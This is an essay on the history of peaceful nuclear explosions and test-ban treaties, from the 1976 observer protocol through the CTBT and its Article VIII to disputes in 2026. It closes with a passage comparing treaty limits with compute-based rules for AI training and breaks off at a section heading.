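The test that Soviet engineers carried out on the canal route in 1971 would have brought no observers. Its three 15-kiloton charges totalled 45 kilotons, so the Soviet Union would not even have had to report their separate yields. Most Soviet peaceful explosions were smaller than that. The elaborate inspections would have applied only to a kind of project that the Soviet Union had planned but never carried out.

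### What the observers could not learn

At the end of the canal example, the observers would have known that 20 charges had gone off and that each had released about 60 kilotons, but not whether any of them was a prototype warhead. The protocol barred them from seeking access "by physical, visual or technical means" to the inside of the canister that held a charge, and they could not see the design documents or the firing equipment. Only the people who had built a charge knew whether it was new, so nobody could enforce the ban on testing new explosives.

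The measurements could even have helped a designer who was cheating. The hosts received copies of the observers' data, so they would have had an accurate yield for every charge. By Nordyke's account, that could be enough to confirm a new design.

According to the American briefing, the inspections provided a basic ability, at all yields, to confirm that an explosion's circumstances were consistent with its stated purpose. But a genuine canal project could still include a warhead test.

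This hardly mattered in 1976, because American negotiators wanted only to stop peaceful explosions from providing weapon benefits that the 150-kiloton limit had ruled out. Below that limit, each country could openly test weapons at its own site, with any instruments it wanted and no foreign observers, so it gained little by disguising a weapon test as a peaceful explosion. The equal limits worked because they made an explosion's purpose almost irrelevant, but they could do this only while weapon tests remained lawful. Once governments discussed banning weapon tests, an equal limit would have meant banning peaceful explosions too, and any exception for them would have restored the incentive to cheat.

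Even checking yields caused disputes. By 1985 the United States had sent 13 inquiries about Soviet explosions that seemed too large, and the Soviet Union had sent eight in return. Timerbaev attributes many of these inquiries to geology, because an explosion in the hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan produced stronger seismic waves than an equal explosion in Nevada. In 1988 the two countries tested their measuring methods together. According to the leader of the Soviet team, the Nevada explosion, which was supposed to stay within 150 kilotons, had a yield of 180.

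The US Senate would not approve the treaties until the governments had negotiated stricter protocols, which they signed in June 1990. The new protocol on peaceful explosions forbids any group of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons unless the parties first agree on special procedures, so the canal salvo was no longer allowed automatically. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet peaceful explosion had taken place more than two years earlier, so there was never one for the observers to attend.

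### The explosion service that nobody used

Meanwhile the IAEA was preparing to provide the explosions that Article V of the NPT had promised to states without nuclear weapons. Delcoigne, who worked in the agency's small unit on the subject, describes these preparations up to 1975 in *A Review of IAEA Activities Relating to PNE*. The agency held four international technical meetings, and in 1972 its board approved guidelines for observing an explosion. By the end of 1974 it had procedures for the early stages of a request and a register of states willing to supply explosives or advice.

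Few governments asked about using peaceful nuclear explosions. Romania asked about uses in oil wells, and Czechoslovakia about freeing natural gas. In 1971 Madagascar asked whether a nuclear explosion could clear rock obstructing a harbour project. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all offered to send experts, but Madagascar did not pursue the idea. By late 1975 no government had asked for help with a defined project.

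The agency continued its preparations in June 1975, when its board created an advisory group to study the law, safety and economics of a service, including how it compared with non-nuclear methods. In its resolution, which appears in the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1975), the board also asked for advice on the agreements that Article V required. Thirty-nine states attended the first meeting, including India, Pakistan, Argentina and South Africa. The board adopted the group's report in September 1977, according to Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament. That autumn the UN General Assembly was still calling for more study, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1977* (1978).

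No state ever received an explosion under Article V. Lack of demand is the simplest explanation, and Delcoigne's account supports it. The promised low price had little appeal when the American programme had failed to produce a single commercial project. A harbour or canal near a border would also have conflicted with the 1963 treaty. The governments keenest on the technology, India and Brazil, had stayed out of the NPT and wanted to make their own explosives. No supplier ever had to take a device abroad and guard it, so supplier custody was never tested.

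### The test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, he wanted to end all weapon tests. The Soviet Union said it did too, but its draft treaty did not ban peaceful explosions. The year before, Timerbaev had told American diplomats that Moscow hoped to continue such explosions even under a full test ban, according to Matlock in *Telegram 16455 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*. Timerbaev thought the 1976 treaty offered a good basis for this, but admitted there were many technical obstacles.

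Before 1963, American and Soviet negotiators had considered allowing a peaceful explosion if the other side could first inspect the explosive's internal design. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, American supporters of peaceful explosions thought this condition would end their programme, because neither government was likely to show its designs to the other. They asked instead for a fixed quota of explosions, which would still have allowed a military benefit from the explosions.

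Carter's officials looked at the problem again in early 1977. The working group behind the State Department paper could find no inspection procedure that would assure one country that the other was gaining nothing for its weapons. It then considered four arrangements that relied on much closer cooperation:

- **Registration.** Each country would register a few designs, and inspectors would compare the electronic signals and radioactive debris of every explosion with the registered ones. But a country could register warheads from its own stockpile and use peaceful explosions to check that they still worked.
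- **Warehousing.** The two countries would place several years' supply of explosives under international guard. Sooner or later they would have to restock the warehouse, which could let new designs in.
- **Supply by the observer.** The United States would provide and fire the explosives for Soviet projects. This made substitution very difficult, but melted rock left in the ground would reveal American designs, and the Americans would gain the design experience.
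- **A joint programme.** The two countries would disclose their designs or develop explosives together. Other countries might reasonably see this as a joint weapons programme.

These schemes mostly shared the military benefit or moved it to someone else. Every agency involved in the study preferred a complete ban, and the United States had almost no peaceful programme left to protect, so the study was not neutral. The group also admitted that it had not examined any of the four schemes in detail.

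American, Soviet and British delegations met in Geneva that July. Warnke told Carter afterwards, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)*, that all three regarded peaceful explosions as by far the most serious obstacle to a treaty. The Americans argued that such explosions would maintain weapon designers' skills and facilities, provide data on the effects of nuclear explosions, and help a country judge its stockpile's reliability. The Soviet delegation thought it could prevent any military benefit by freezing the designs and banning diagnostic measurements. Inspectors would check each explosion's total yield, its fission yield and the proportions of certain radioactive products.

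The Soviet proposal was a serious attempt to stop countries from developing new designs, although Warnke doubted that every change would be detected. It did much less to stop them from checking the reliability of existing warheads, since a frozen design might be very close to one already in service. The American argument about keeping designers in practice was weaker than it sounded, because the working group had itself suggested preserving the American laboratories' research capability and readiness to test under a ban. Still, laboratory work would not have given designers the experience of firing a device. A Soviet military delegate privately conceded that peaceful explosions would bring some military benefit, though he played it down.

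The delegations also disagreed about how other countries would react. The Soviet side said that a ban would give some states an excuse to develop their own explosives, as the only way left to get the benefits. The Americans answered that few countries had shown any interest, and that important states outside the NPT would reject a treaty that let only the existing nuclear powers carry out explosions. Some evidence for the American view came from India, where senior officials told an American visitor that it would help their prime minister if both superpowers gave up peaceful explosions.

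Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation, also ran the Soviet peaceful programme, and he insisted that there would be no treaty unless it permitted peaceful explosions. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance*, Vance and Warnke therefore urged Carter that September to appeal to Morokhov's superiors. They warned that if peaceful explosions stayed lawful, both countries would end up running programmes for the military benefit, because neither could risk letting the other gain it alone. They also proposed a way for Moscow to save face. The treaty would prohibit peaceful explosions for the time being, and the parties would keep reviewing whether there was a way to eliminate the military benefit.

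On 2 November 1977 the Soviet delegation offered to include a moratorium on peaceful explosions in a protocol to the test ban. According to a note to Warnke's November memorandum, Brezhnev told the American ambassador a week later that the decision "was not easy" because it directly affected the national economic plan. In December the Americans presented a working paper that paired the weapon-test ban with a protocol on peaceful explosions.

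After the concession, the parties still disagreed about verification and about whether the ban should lapse if France and China stayed out. The talks ended in 1980 without agreement, and the Reagan administration then decided that a comprehensive ban was not in America's interest for the time being. Because the Soviet Union had offered the moratorium only as part of a treaty, its engineers continued their explosions.

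### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil had claimed since 1967 that it was free to make peaceful nuclear explosives, and Argentina also kept that option open. Both stayed outside the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and each built plants that could have produced material for a bomb. Neither could easily give up its claim while the other kept its own.

In November 1990, at Foz do Iguaçu on their shared border, Argentina and Brazil declared a common nuclear policy, set up a joint system to account for nuclear material and began inspecting each other's facilities, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. In the *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), signed on 18 July, both renounced testing, using, making or acquiring any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

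In 1967 Brazil told the Geneva committee that it could renounce nuclear explosives only if every other country did the same. In 1991 it renounced them even though the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals. But Argentina, the neighbour whose explosives would have worried Brazil most, was now under the same rule, and Brazilian inspectors could visit Argentine plants to check. That December the two countries also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

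## The ban on all nuclear explosions, 1994 to 2026

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, successor to the Geneva committee that had negotiated the NPT, began work on a treaty to end nuclear tests. The Cold War was over, and Russia, France and the United States had each suspended testing. A ban on weapon tests would rule out the approach of the 1970s, which had allowed weapon tests and peaceful explosions up to the same limit. Governments would have to either ban peaceful explosions as well or find a way to verify an explosion's purpose, which negotiators had failed to do since 1965.

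The negotiators also had a deadline. In May 1995 the parties to the NPT made that treaty permanent. Graham, who worked on the extension as President Clinton's arms control envoy, writes in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) that the main political concession was a promise to finish the test ban by the end of 1996. The test ban talks required consensus, so the deadline gave bargaining power to any government willing to miss it.

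*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) is the fullest history of the talks. Rebecca Johnson had campaigned for a test ban and reported from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organisations, so she is not a neutral source on how campaigners changed delegates' minds. The conference's own records support her account of what governments wanted.

### Why zero

Delegates first had to decide how small a weapon test the treaty should forbid. Each nuclear power sought an exception that would protect its own arsenal, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Britain and France wanted to test the safety of warheads in "exceptional circumstances", and China wanted to allow civilian explosions. There was also talk of a threshold, a yield below which the ban would not apply, and the institute lists the figures that each government reportedly had in mind.

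| Government | Threshold it wanted or would accept |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent |
| Britain | 40 to 50 kilograms |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | Officially none, but hundreds of tons if there had to be one |

The highest French figure is more than 100,000 times the American one. An explosion at the American figure, equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, requires the fission of only about a tenth of a milligram of plutonium. In such a test, which designers call a hydronuclear experiment, a chain reaction starts to grow and dies out almost at once. Other delegations objected even to the American figure because they believed American designers were skilled enough to learn a lot from so small a test. A threshold high enough to be useful to France would have been even more useful to the United States.

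In August 1995 France and the United States backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and Britain followed in September. Johnson describes the Russian government as furious, and it did not formally agree until 14 May 1996. The nuclear powers accepted the ban partly because they kept the option of testing again. Russia's statement, which closely resembled an earlier American one, said the country would maintain its laboratories and a "basic potential" for renewing tests. It also asserted Russia's right to leave the treaty if there was no other way to be confident in a key warhead.

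A higher limit would have been easier to verify than zero. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), Austria's ambassador argued that the treaty should ban only what could be verified, but still supported zero and accepted some vagueness about hydronuclear experiments, which nobody could verify. The better argument for zero is that an accuser has to prove only that a nuclear explosion took place, not how large it was. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent years disputing whether particular explosions exceeded 150 kilotons. With a threshold of ten tons, an accused government could always claim that its test had yielded nine.

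### What zero leaves lawful

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. All five nuclear-weapon states understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

That understanding permits subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives crush a small amount of plutonium without making it supercritical. Some atoms still split. Suppose each fission causes 0.9 more on average. A thousand initial fissions then cause 900, which cause 810, and the total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10,000, as the reaction dies away. The energy from 10,000 fissions is far too small to feel. An experiment crosses the legal limit when the average exceeds one and the reaction starts to grow. The term "zero yield" is slightly loose, because subcritical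 experiments do release a little nuclear energy.

China had proposed to ban any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy". Read literally, the phrase could have covered subcritical experiments too. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador, withdrew it in March 1996 to speed up the talks.

Laboratory fusion is also lawful under the five powers' understanding, because it involves no fission chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress a pellet of deuterium and tritium until it fuses. One shot in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules, about as much as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. That is the same order of magnitude as the yield of the hydronuclear tests that the treaty forbids. Weapon designers use the results of the facility's fusion experiments.

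Several governments thought these permissions were too broad. The US Department of Energy announced in November 1995 that it would begin subcritical experiments on warhead components, and Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva. Atal Behari Vajpayee, soon to be India's prime minister, had told a United Nations committee in October that refining warheads by new techniques would violate the spirit of a test ban. Indonesia, and later Iran, proposed banning all nuclear weapon tests, including those without an explosion.

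A ban that also covered experiments without a nuclear explosion would have had to depend on their purpose. Crushing a piece of plutonium is a weapon test if the experimenters want to learn about warheads and physics research if they want to learn about plutonium. The drafters avoided this problem by banning only explosions, whatever their purpose. A one-kiloton nuclear charge for closing a burning gas well is therefore illegal, while an experiment done openly for warhead work is legal as long as the chain reaction does not sustain itself. This makes the rule much easier to apply, but it also favours countries with advanced laboratories and long records of past tests, as India rightly complained.

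### China's case for civilian explosions

Sha set out China's argument for peaceful explosions at the same March meeting. He said no arms control treaty should hinder the peaceful use of science and technology. He described China as a populous developing country, short of energy and minerals per person, that "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". He added that the NPT and the Latin American treaty both permitted peaceful explosions. China shared the worry about misuse, but thought a strict approval procedure and international monitoring at the site could address it.

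By 1996 it was hard to defend calling peaceful nuclear explosions "promising". China's delegation acknowledged that the United States and the Soviet Union had abandoned their programmes after gaining few, if any, economic benefits. A senior Chinese general argued only that this record was not bad enough to justify banning the technology. The treaties Sha cited as precedents were also weaker support than he suggested. Under the NPT, most members can receive peaceful explosions only as a service from the nuclear-weapon states, and the Latin American signatories had never agreed on what their treaty allowed.

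The stronger half of China's argument was that the ban would last forever. Nobody could know what engineers might want to do in a hundred years. But that is a reason to let the rule be changed later, which a treaty can do without permitting any explosions now. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, made this point to China when he suggested relying on the treaty's amendment procedure.

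Monitoring at the site had the same weakness as in 1976, because inspectors could not have told what the designers learned from an explosion. China also stood to learn more than its rivals. It had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and was still testing. Austria's ambassador predicted that there would always be doubt about whether an explosion was peaceful or military, and that checking could become "highly controversial".

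Johnson writes that for two years most delegates thought China's demand was a bargaining chip, to be traded for something it wanted more. They began to doubt this as the Chinese delegation kept putting effort and prestige into a position that almost nobody else supported. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report on the country's role, suggests that their first view was right. It lists the abuse of inspections and the conditions for the treaty's entry into force, but not peaceful explosions, as issues on which China held out late in the talks.

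### Who would be allowed to explode what

China knew that other countries feared a loophole for newcomers, so it proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states carry out peaceful explosions, under strict international monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union had taken roughly the same position in 1967. India opposed it again, this time with a small amendment that would also have admitted "States Parties which had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". India was the only country outside the five nuclear-weapon states that had done so.

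According to Johnson, India wanted recognition as a nuclear power, which the NPT's 1967 cut-off date ruled out, or, failing that, to make trouble for China. The amendment served the second aim well because China could not easily explain why its own peaceful explosions would be acceptable and India's would not, when both governments relied on a declared purpose. Pakistan, which was close to China but feared India more, had already opposed any exception. Its delegation said that "so-called peaceful nuclear explosions contribute towards nuclear proliferation".

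In February 1996 Iran proposed a draft treaty that would have let a government ask the conference of all the treaty's members to approve a particular explosion "in exceptional circumstances". The government would have had to demonstrate a real scientific or civilian benefit, and four-fifths of the members would have had to agree. Inspectors would then have verified that the explosion was purely peaceful.

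Russian diplomats circulated a different idea, that the treaty should impose a moratorium on peaceful explosions until somebody found a way to conduct them without any military benefit. They based it on a suggestion from the talks of 1977 to 1980 but never formally proposed it.

Both ideas attracted governments that had until then opposed peaceful explosions, because they feared that China would otherwise refuse to sign and assumed that nobody would ever meet the conditions.

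### The cost of an exception nobody would use

Opponents answered that the exception could do harm even if no explosion took place. A government asking for permission would have to support its request with evidence about the device, which implied a right to research such devices. If every member had that right, the test ban would contradict the NPT, under which most members had promised not to make nuclear explosives. If only the nuclear-weapon states had it, the test ban would entrench their privilege, and perhaps extend it to a country such as India that had stayed outside the NPT. Johnson found that Iranian diplomats gave ambiguous answers when asked which they meant.

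The condition of no military benefit made this worse. To show that weapon designers would learn nothing from an explosion, a laboratory would have to design a device for that purpose, model how it behaved, and persuade experts from other countries. This would take a research programme, and weapon designers were the people best qualified to run it, as they had been for the cleaner charges meant for digging canals. Campaigners in Geneva warned delegates that a seemingly harmless concession to China could become "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories".

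The warning probably overstated the effect on the five nuclear powers. They already planned to spend heavily on keeping their laboratories in working order without explosions, so they had little need for another reason to maintain them. The warning is more convincing for other countries, where a government could have used a civilian purpose to justify work it had no other respectable way to start, as India's did before 1974.

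Canada accepted the same reasoning. Its ambassador, Mark Moher, said that writing the concept into the treaty would at least give it fresh recognition, despite 30 years of experience, and might well encourage research and development, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). By the end of March most of the conference had turned against both the Iranian and the Russian ideas. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition.

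### The compromise of June 1996

China next approached the other nuclear powers. Johnson's sources told her that Sha offered to accept the wording most delegations wanted for Article I in return for a new Article II, which would permit a peaceful explosion if every member of the treaty agreed. When the offer became known, opponents mobilised again. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, left peaceful explosions out of the complete draft he presented on 28 May.

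On 6 June Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful explosions. Two days later China exploded a nuclear device and announced that it would carry out one more test before stopping. Germany's foreign minister said the test devalued the flexibility China had just shown.

At the meeting of 13 June, Moher looked for a concession to China outside the treaty. He suggested that China could make a formal statement, or that the conference's president could put the Chinese view on record when the talks ended. Japan's ambassador said opposition to peaceful explosions was "almost consensus" in the conference and urged China to accept Ramaker's text without conditions.

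China wanted words in the treaty itself. On 18 June it proposed that every review conference, the periodic meeting at which members examine how a treaty is working, should consider peaceful explosions. If the members agreed by consensus, they would immediately start arranging for explosions to take place. Canada then offered to work on the text with China, and the two delegations changed it in three ways:

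- They moved the provision from a new Article II, next to the basic ban, to Article VIII, which deals with reviews.
- The subject would come up only if a member asked for it.
- Agreement at the review conference would no longer lead directly to arrangements for an explosion. It would lead to a proposal to amend the treaty, which would have to go through the amendment procedure as well.

Ramaker put this version into his second draft on 28 June. It let China tell its public that peaceful nuclear explosions were still possible, while everyone else could be confident that none would take place. The arrangement resembles the face-saving formula that Vance and Warnke suggested for Moscow in 1977.

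### Articles I and VIII

Article I requires each member not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and to prohibit and prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Its second paragraph bars members from causing, encouraging or taking part in such an explosion by anyone else.

The ban ends with the words "or any other nuclear explosion", which Graham writes the drafters included to make clear that the treaty covers peaceful explosions too. They took the phrase from the test ban of 1963 but left out that treaty's list of environments, so that nobody could look for a place the list had missed. The second paragraph rules out an arrangement that the NPT had left open, in which a nuclear power carries out the explosion on a customer's territory. The supplier would break the treaty by firing the device, and the customer by inviting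 the explosion.

Article I bans nuclear explosions but not making or keeping nuclear explosives. In 1967 Brazil said it could renounce such devices only if every state did so at the same time, and the test ban meets that condition only for explosions. A nuclear-weapon state may still build a device suited to digging canals but may not detonate it.

Article VIII lays down the steps by which a peaceful explosion could become lawful:

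1. A member asks a review conference to consider permitting underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.
2. The review conference decides by consensus that it may permit them.
3. It begins work on recommending an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits of such nuclear explosions".
4. An amendment conference adopts the amendment.

Johnson describes the fourth step as a second consensus. Graham states the rule more exactly: a majority of all members must vote in favour, and none may vote against. A government that disliked the idea could abstain at this stage without stopping it, but a single determined opponent can block the proposal at either conference.

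About 179 states have ratified the treaty. Under Iran's plan, 144 of them could have approved an explosion against the wishes of the other 35. Under Article VIII, Pakistan alone could block an Indian proposal if both countries joined the treaty, and the United States could block a Chinese one.

In its analysis of the treaty, reproduced in FAS's *Article VIII*, the American government told the Senate how it would use that power. It said that an amendment permitting peaceful explosions would probably have to change Article I as well, and that the United States knew of no way to rule out a military benefit from such explosions and did not foresee finding one.

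The clause still contains the condition that had alarmed opponents of the Iranian and Russian ideas, so a laboratory could in principle cite it as a reason to study explosions without military benefit. Johnson replies that an amendment is now too unlikely to justify any research programme. This seems right, and it means the veto protects the ban, since the condition alone would give an ambitious laboratory a goal to work towards.

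### The asteroid argument

In April 1996 China gave another reason for keeping open the option of peaceful nuclear explosions. According to *China's Big Bang Theory*, a mocking editorial in the Los Angeles Times, the foreign ministry wanted nuclear explosives available in case an asteroid threatened the Earth. The ministry also mentioned using them to make craters for storing water or oil and to prevent changes in the climate. Its statement said, "The door to peaceful nuclear explosions should not be closed."

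The editorial's derision was not entirely fair. Large asteroids do strike the Earth, though very rarely. The obvious way to deflect a modest one found years ahead would be to crash a spacecraft into it, and NASA altered a small asteroid's orbit this way in September 2022. But a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a very large asteroid, or one found late.

The clause that China won, Article VIII, covers only underground explosions, so it could not be used to permit deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear device. An explosion in space would also violate the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Governments that wanted to do so would need to amend both treaties, agree to overlook them, or withdraw. They would probably find a way in an emergency that threatened everyone. The example still shows a drawback of a rule without exceptions, because the ban forbids even a use whose purpose nobody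 could doubt.

No member has made a request under Article VIII. None can yet, because the treaty has not entered into force, and the first review conference is due ten years after it does.

### How India blocked the treaty's entry into force

By the summer of 1996 India was the main obstacle to the treaty. It had asked the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within ten years, and they had refused. China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty should not take effect unless India, Pakistan and Israel had joined. To avoid naming only those three, Ramaker listed 44 countries with nuclear facilities and required all of them to ratify. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, warned in July that any country that insisted on including India did not want the treaty to enter into force.

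India then used the consensus rule to stop the conference from sending the text to the UN General Assembly, so Australia submitted it there itself. The Assembly approved it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. When the treaty opened for signature on 24 September, the United States signed first and China second.

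The dispute over peaceful explosions did not keep the treaty from entering into force. China dropped its demand to allow them and signed, while India's objections were about nuclear disarmament and its own place on the list of countries that had to ratify. Governments agreed to ban nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, but they also required all 44 listed countries to ratify the treaty, so any one of them could block it.

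### What became of Article V

The NPT still contained its 1968 promise to make peaceful explosions available to members without nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that kept this promise would now violate the test ban.

NPT members dealt with the conflict at their review conference in spring 2000. They agreed by consensus to interpret Article V in light of the CTBT. They left the article in place because amending the NPT is very difficult and would have invited other changes. But under their reading, no member could reasonably demand an explosion while the test ban forbade one. If a conference ever permitted peaceful explosions under Article VIII of the CTBT, the promise in Article V could presumably apply again.

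The consensus of 2000 mattered more because the CTBT was in trouble, the US Senate having voted against ratifying it in October 1999. The consensus gave up the claim to peaceful explosions within the NPT, which was already in force and had far more members than the CTBT then had ratifications. Those members lost little, since by then nobody was asking for an explosion.

### Monitoring without judging purpose

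Only three countries have openly carried out nuclear explosions since the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan each conducted a short series in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). None of the three had signed the treaty, and none claimed a civilian purpose such as looking for oil or moving earth. India did not repeat the civilian label it had used in 1974. We cannot know whether it would have done so if governments had still accepted that label, but by 1998 it wanted recognition as a nuclear power, and a civilian label would have worked against that.

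The treaty's monitoring network is built only to determine whether a nuclear explosion took place. The planned network includes 50 main and 120 auxiliary seismic stations to detect shocks in the ground, 11 stations to detect sound under water, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material. In 2006, when about 60 per cent of the system was in place, 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, although it was small.

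Analysts start with the shape of the seismic signal, which usually distinguishes an explosion from an earthquake. Radioactive gas carried by the wind can then show that the explosion was nuclear. Once the CTBT is in force, members will be able to request a site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council must approve. None of these steps requires anyone to decide what the explosion was for. Under the treaty, debris like that from Chagan in 1965 would be enough to show a breach.

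Large chemical explosions in mines and quarries still cause some confusion because they shake the ground, as nuclear explosions do. The treaty provides for members to report these blasts voluntarily. Here too, the difficulty is identifying what exploded, and instruments can help.

### The treaty's status

As of October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories. In September Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reported that a 179th country had recently ratified it. The treaty requires ratification by 44 particular countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China Daily lists eight of the nine countries. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

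Russia became the ninth in November 2023, when Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing its 2000 ratification. Russian officials said this matched the position of the United States, which had signed in 1996 but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did. It did not claim a right to peaceful explosions, although the Soviet Union had fought for them longer than any other government.

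Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can yet demand an inspection. The monitoring network operates provisionally, and the Arms Control Association considers it more effective than the negotiators expected. The halt to testing depends on national promises and on what governments expect of one another.

### A dispute about very small explosions

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that testing nuclear warheads is the job of the Department of Energy, not the department he named. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile flights. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said a few days later that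 the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions.

*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, and that both denied it. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States returned to full explosive tests, and thought this would give those countries a chance to catch up with American knowledge. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it would learn less from another test than almost any other country would.

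Early in 2026 the American government alleged that China had set off a very low-yield nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says that nobody has independently confirmed the charge and that data from the treaty's network and other civilian seismometers are inconclusive. At such small yields the stations may miss an explosion or record a tremor that could equally have come from a chemical blast or an earthquake.

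A tester can also muffle an explosion by firing it inside a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The air in the cavity absorbs much of the shock before it reaches the rock. In 1966 American scientists tested this in Mississippi by firing a device with a yield of 380 tons in a salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Peaceful explosions made cavities of this kind for storing gas condensate. If the CTBT had allowed them, governments would have had a lawful reason to make cavities that could hide later tests.

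American scientists are trying to get better at detecting the method. On 30 September 2026 they set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the suspicions about China.

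The accusations are all about whether a nuclear chain reaction sustained itself, and none depends on whether the purpose was civilian. China did not answer the charge over Lop Nur by saying that it had been doing engineering, and that answer would have been inconsistent with the treaty it had signed, which bans nuclear explosions for engineering too. Banning nuclear explosions whatever their purpose still left some disputes about what counts as one. A subcritical experiment and a tiny nuclear test can take place in the same tunnel, with the same materials and for the same military reasons, and look alike in seismometer readings taken hundreds of kilometres away.

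Observers at the site could verify this boundary more easily than a test's purpose, because a growing chain reaction releases far more neutrons and gamma rays than one that dies away. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said that the United States was open to arrangements for countries to use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. The Arms Control Association, which had recommended confidence-building measures at test sites as early as 2005, urged the nuclear powers in October 2026 to begin technical talks. That month the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

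In November Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation in Vienna, warned that renewed testing, or a first test by a new country, could set off a "domino effect" and get out of control, according to Sputnik's *《全面禁止核試驗條約》組織：恢復核試驗可能引發“多米諾骨牌效應”* (2026). At the start of December 2026, no country had openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017.

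## Rules for AI training by computing power and by purpose, 2023 to 2026

The CTBT can ban every nuclear explosion because a self-sustaining chain reaction either happens or does not. AI training has no comparable event. A company training a frontier model uses the same basic arithmetic as a student training a small model on a laptop, but vastly more of it. A rule for AI training that ignores purpose therefore needs a numerical limit, which makes it more like the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 than the ban of 1996.

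Most lawmakers and treaty drafters who want a numerical threshold have chosen training compute. As Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers can estimate compute before they start training. Regulating models by their dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it.

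### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers call the numbers that training adjusts parameters, and they use software to cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes two operations plus four, so:

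training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/75 as much.

The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would make the result 18 times too high.

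An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved and the running time. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed would take two months to train the smaller model and more than twelve years to train the larger one, so developers use thousands of chips. This estimate and the formula rely on different evidence, so an inspector can use each to check the other.

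People disagree about which computation to include in the total. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, some people would count only pre-training, the initial training on general data. Others would also count post-training, which is any later training, and even the computation customers use when they run the model.

### A draft treaty with a ceiling

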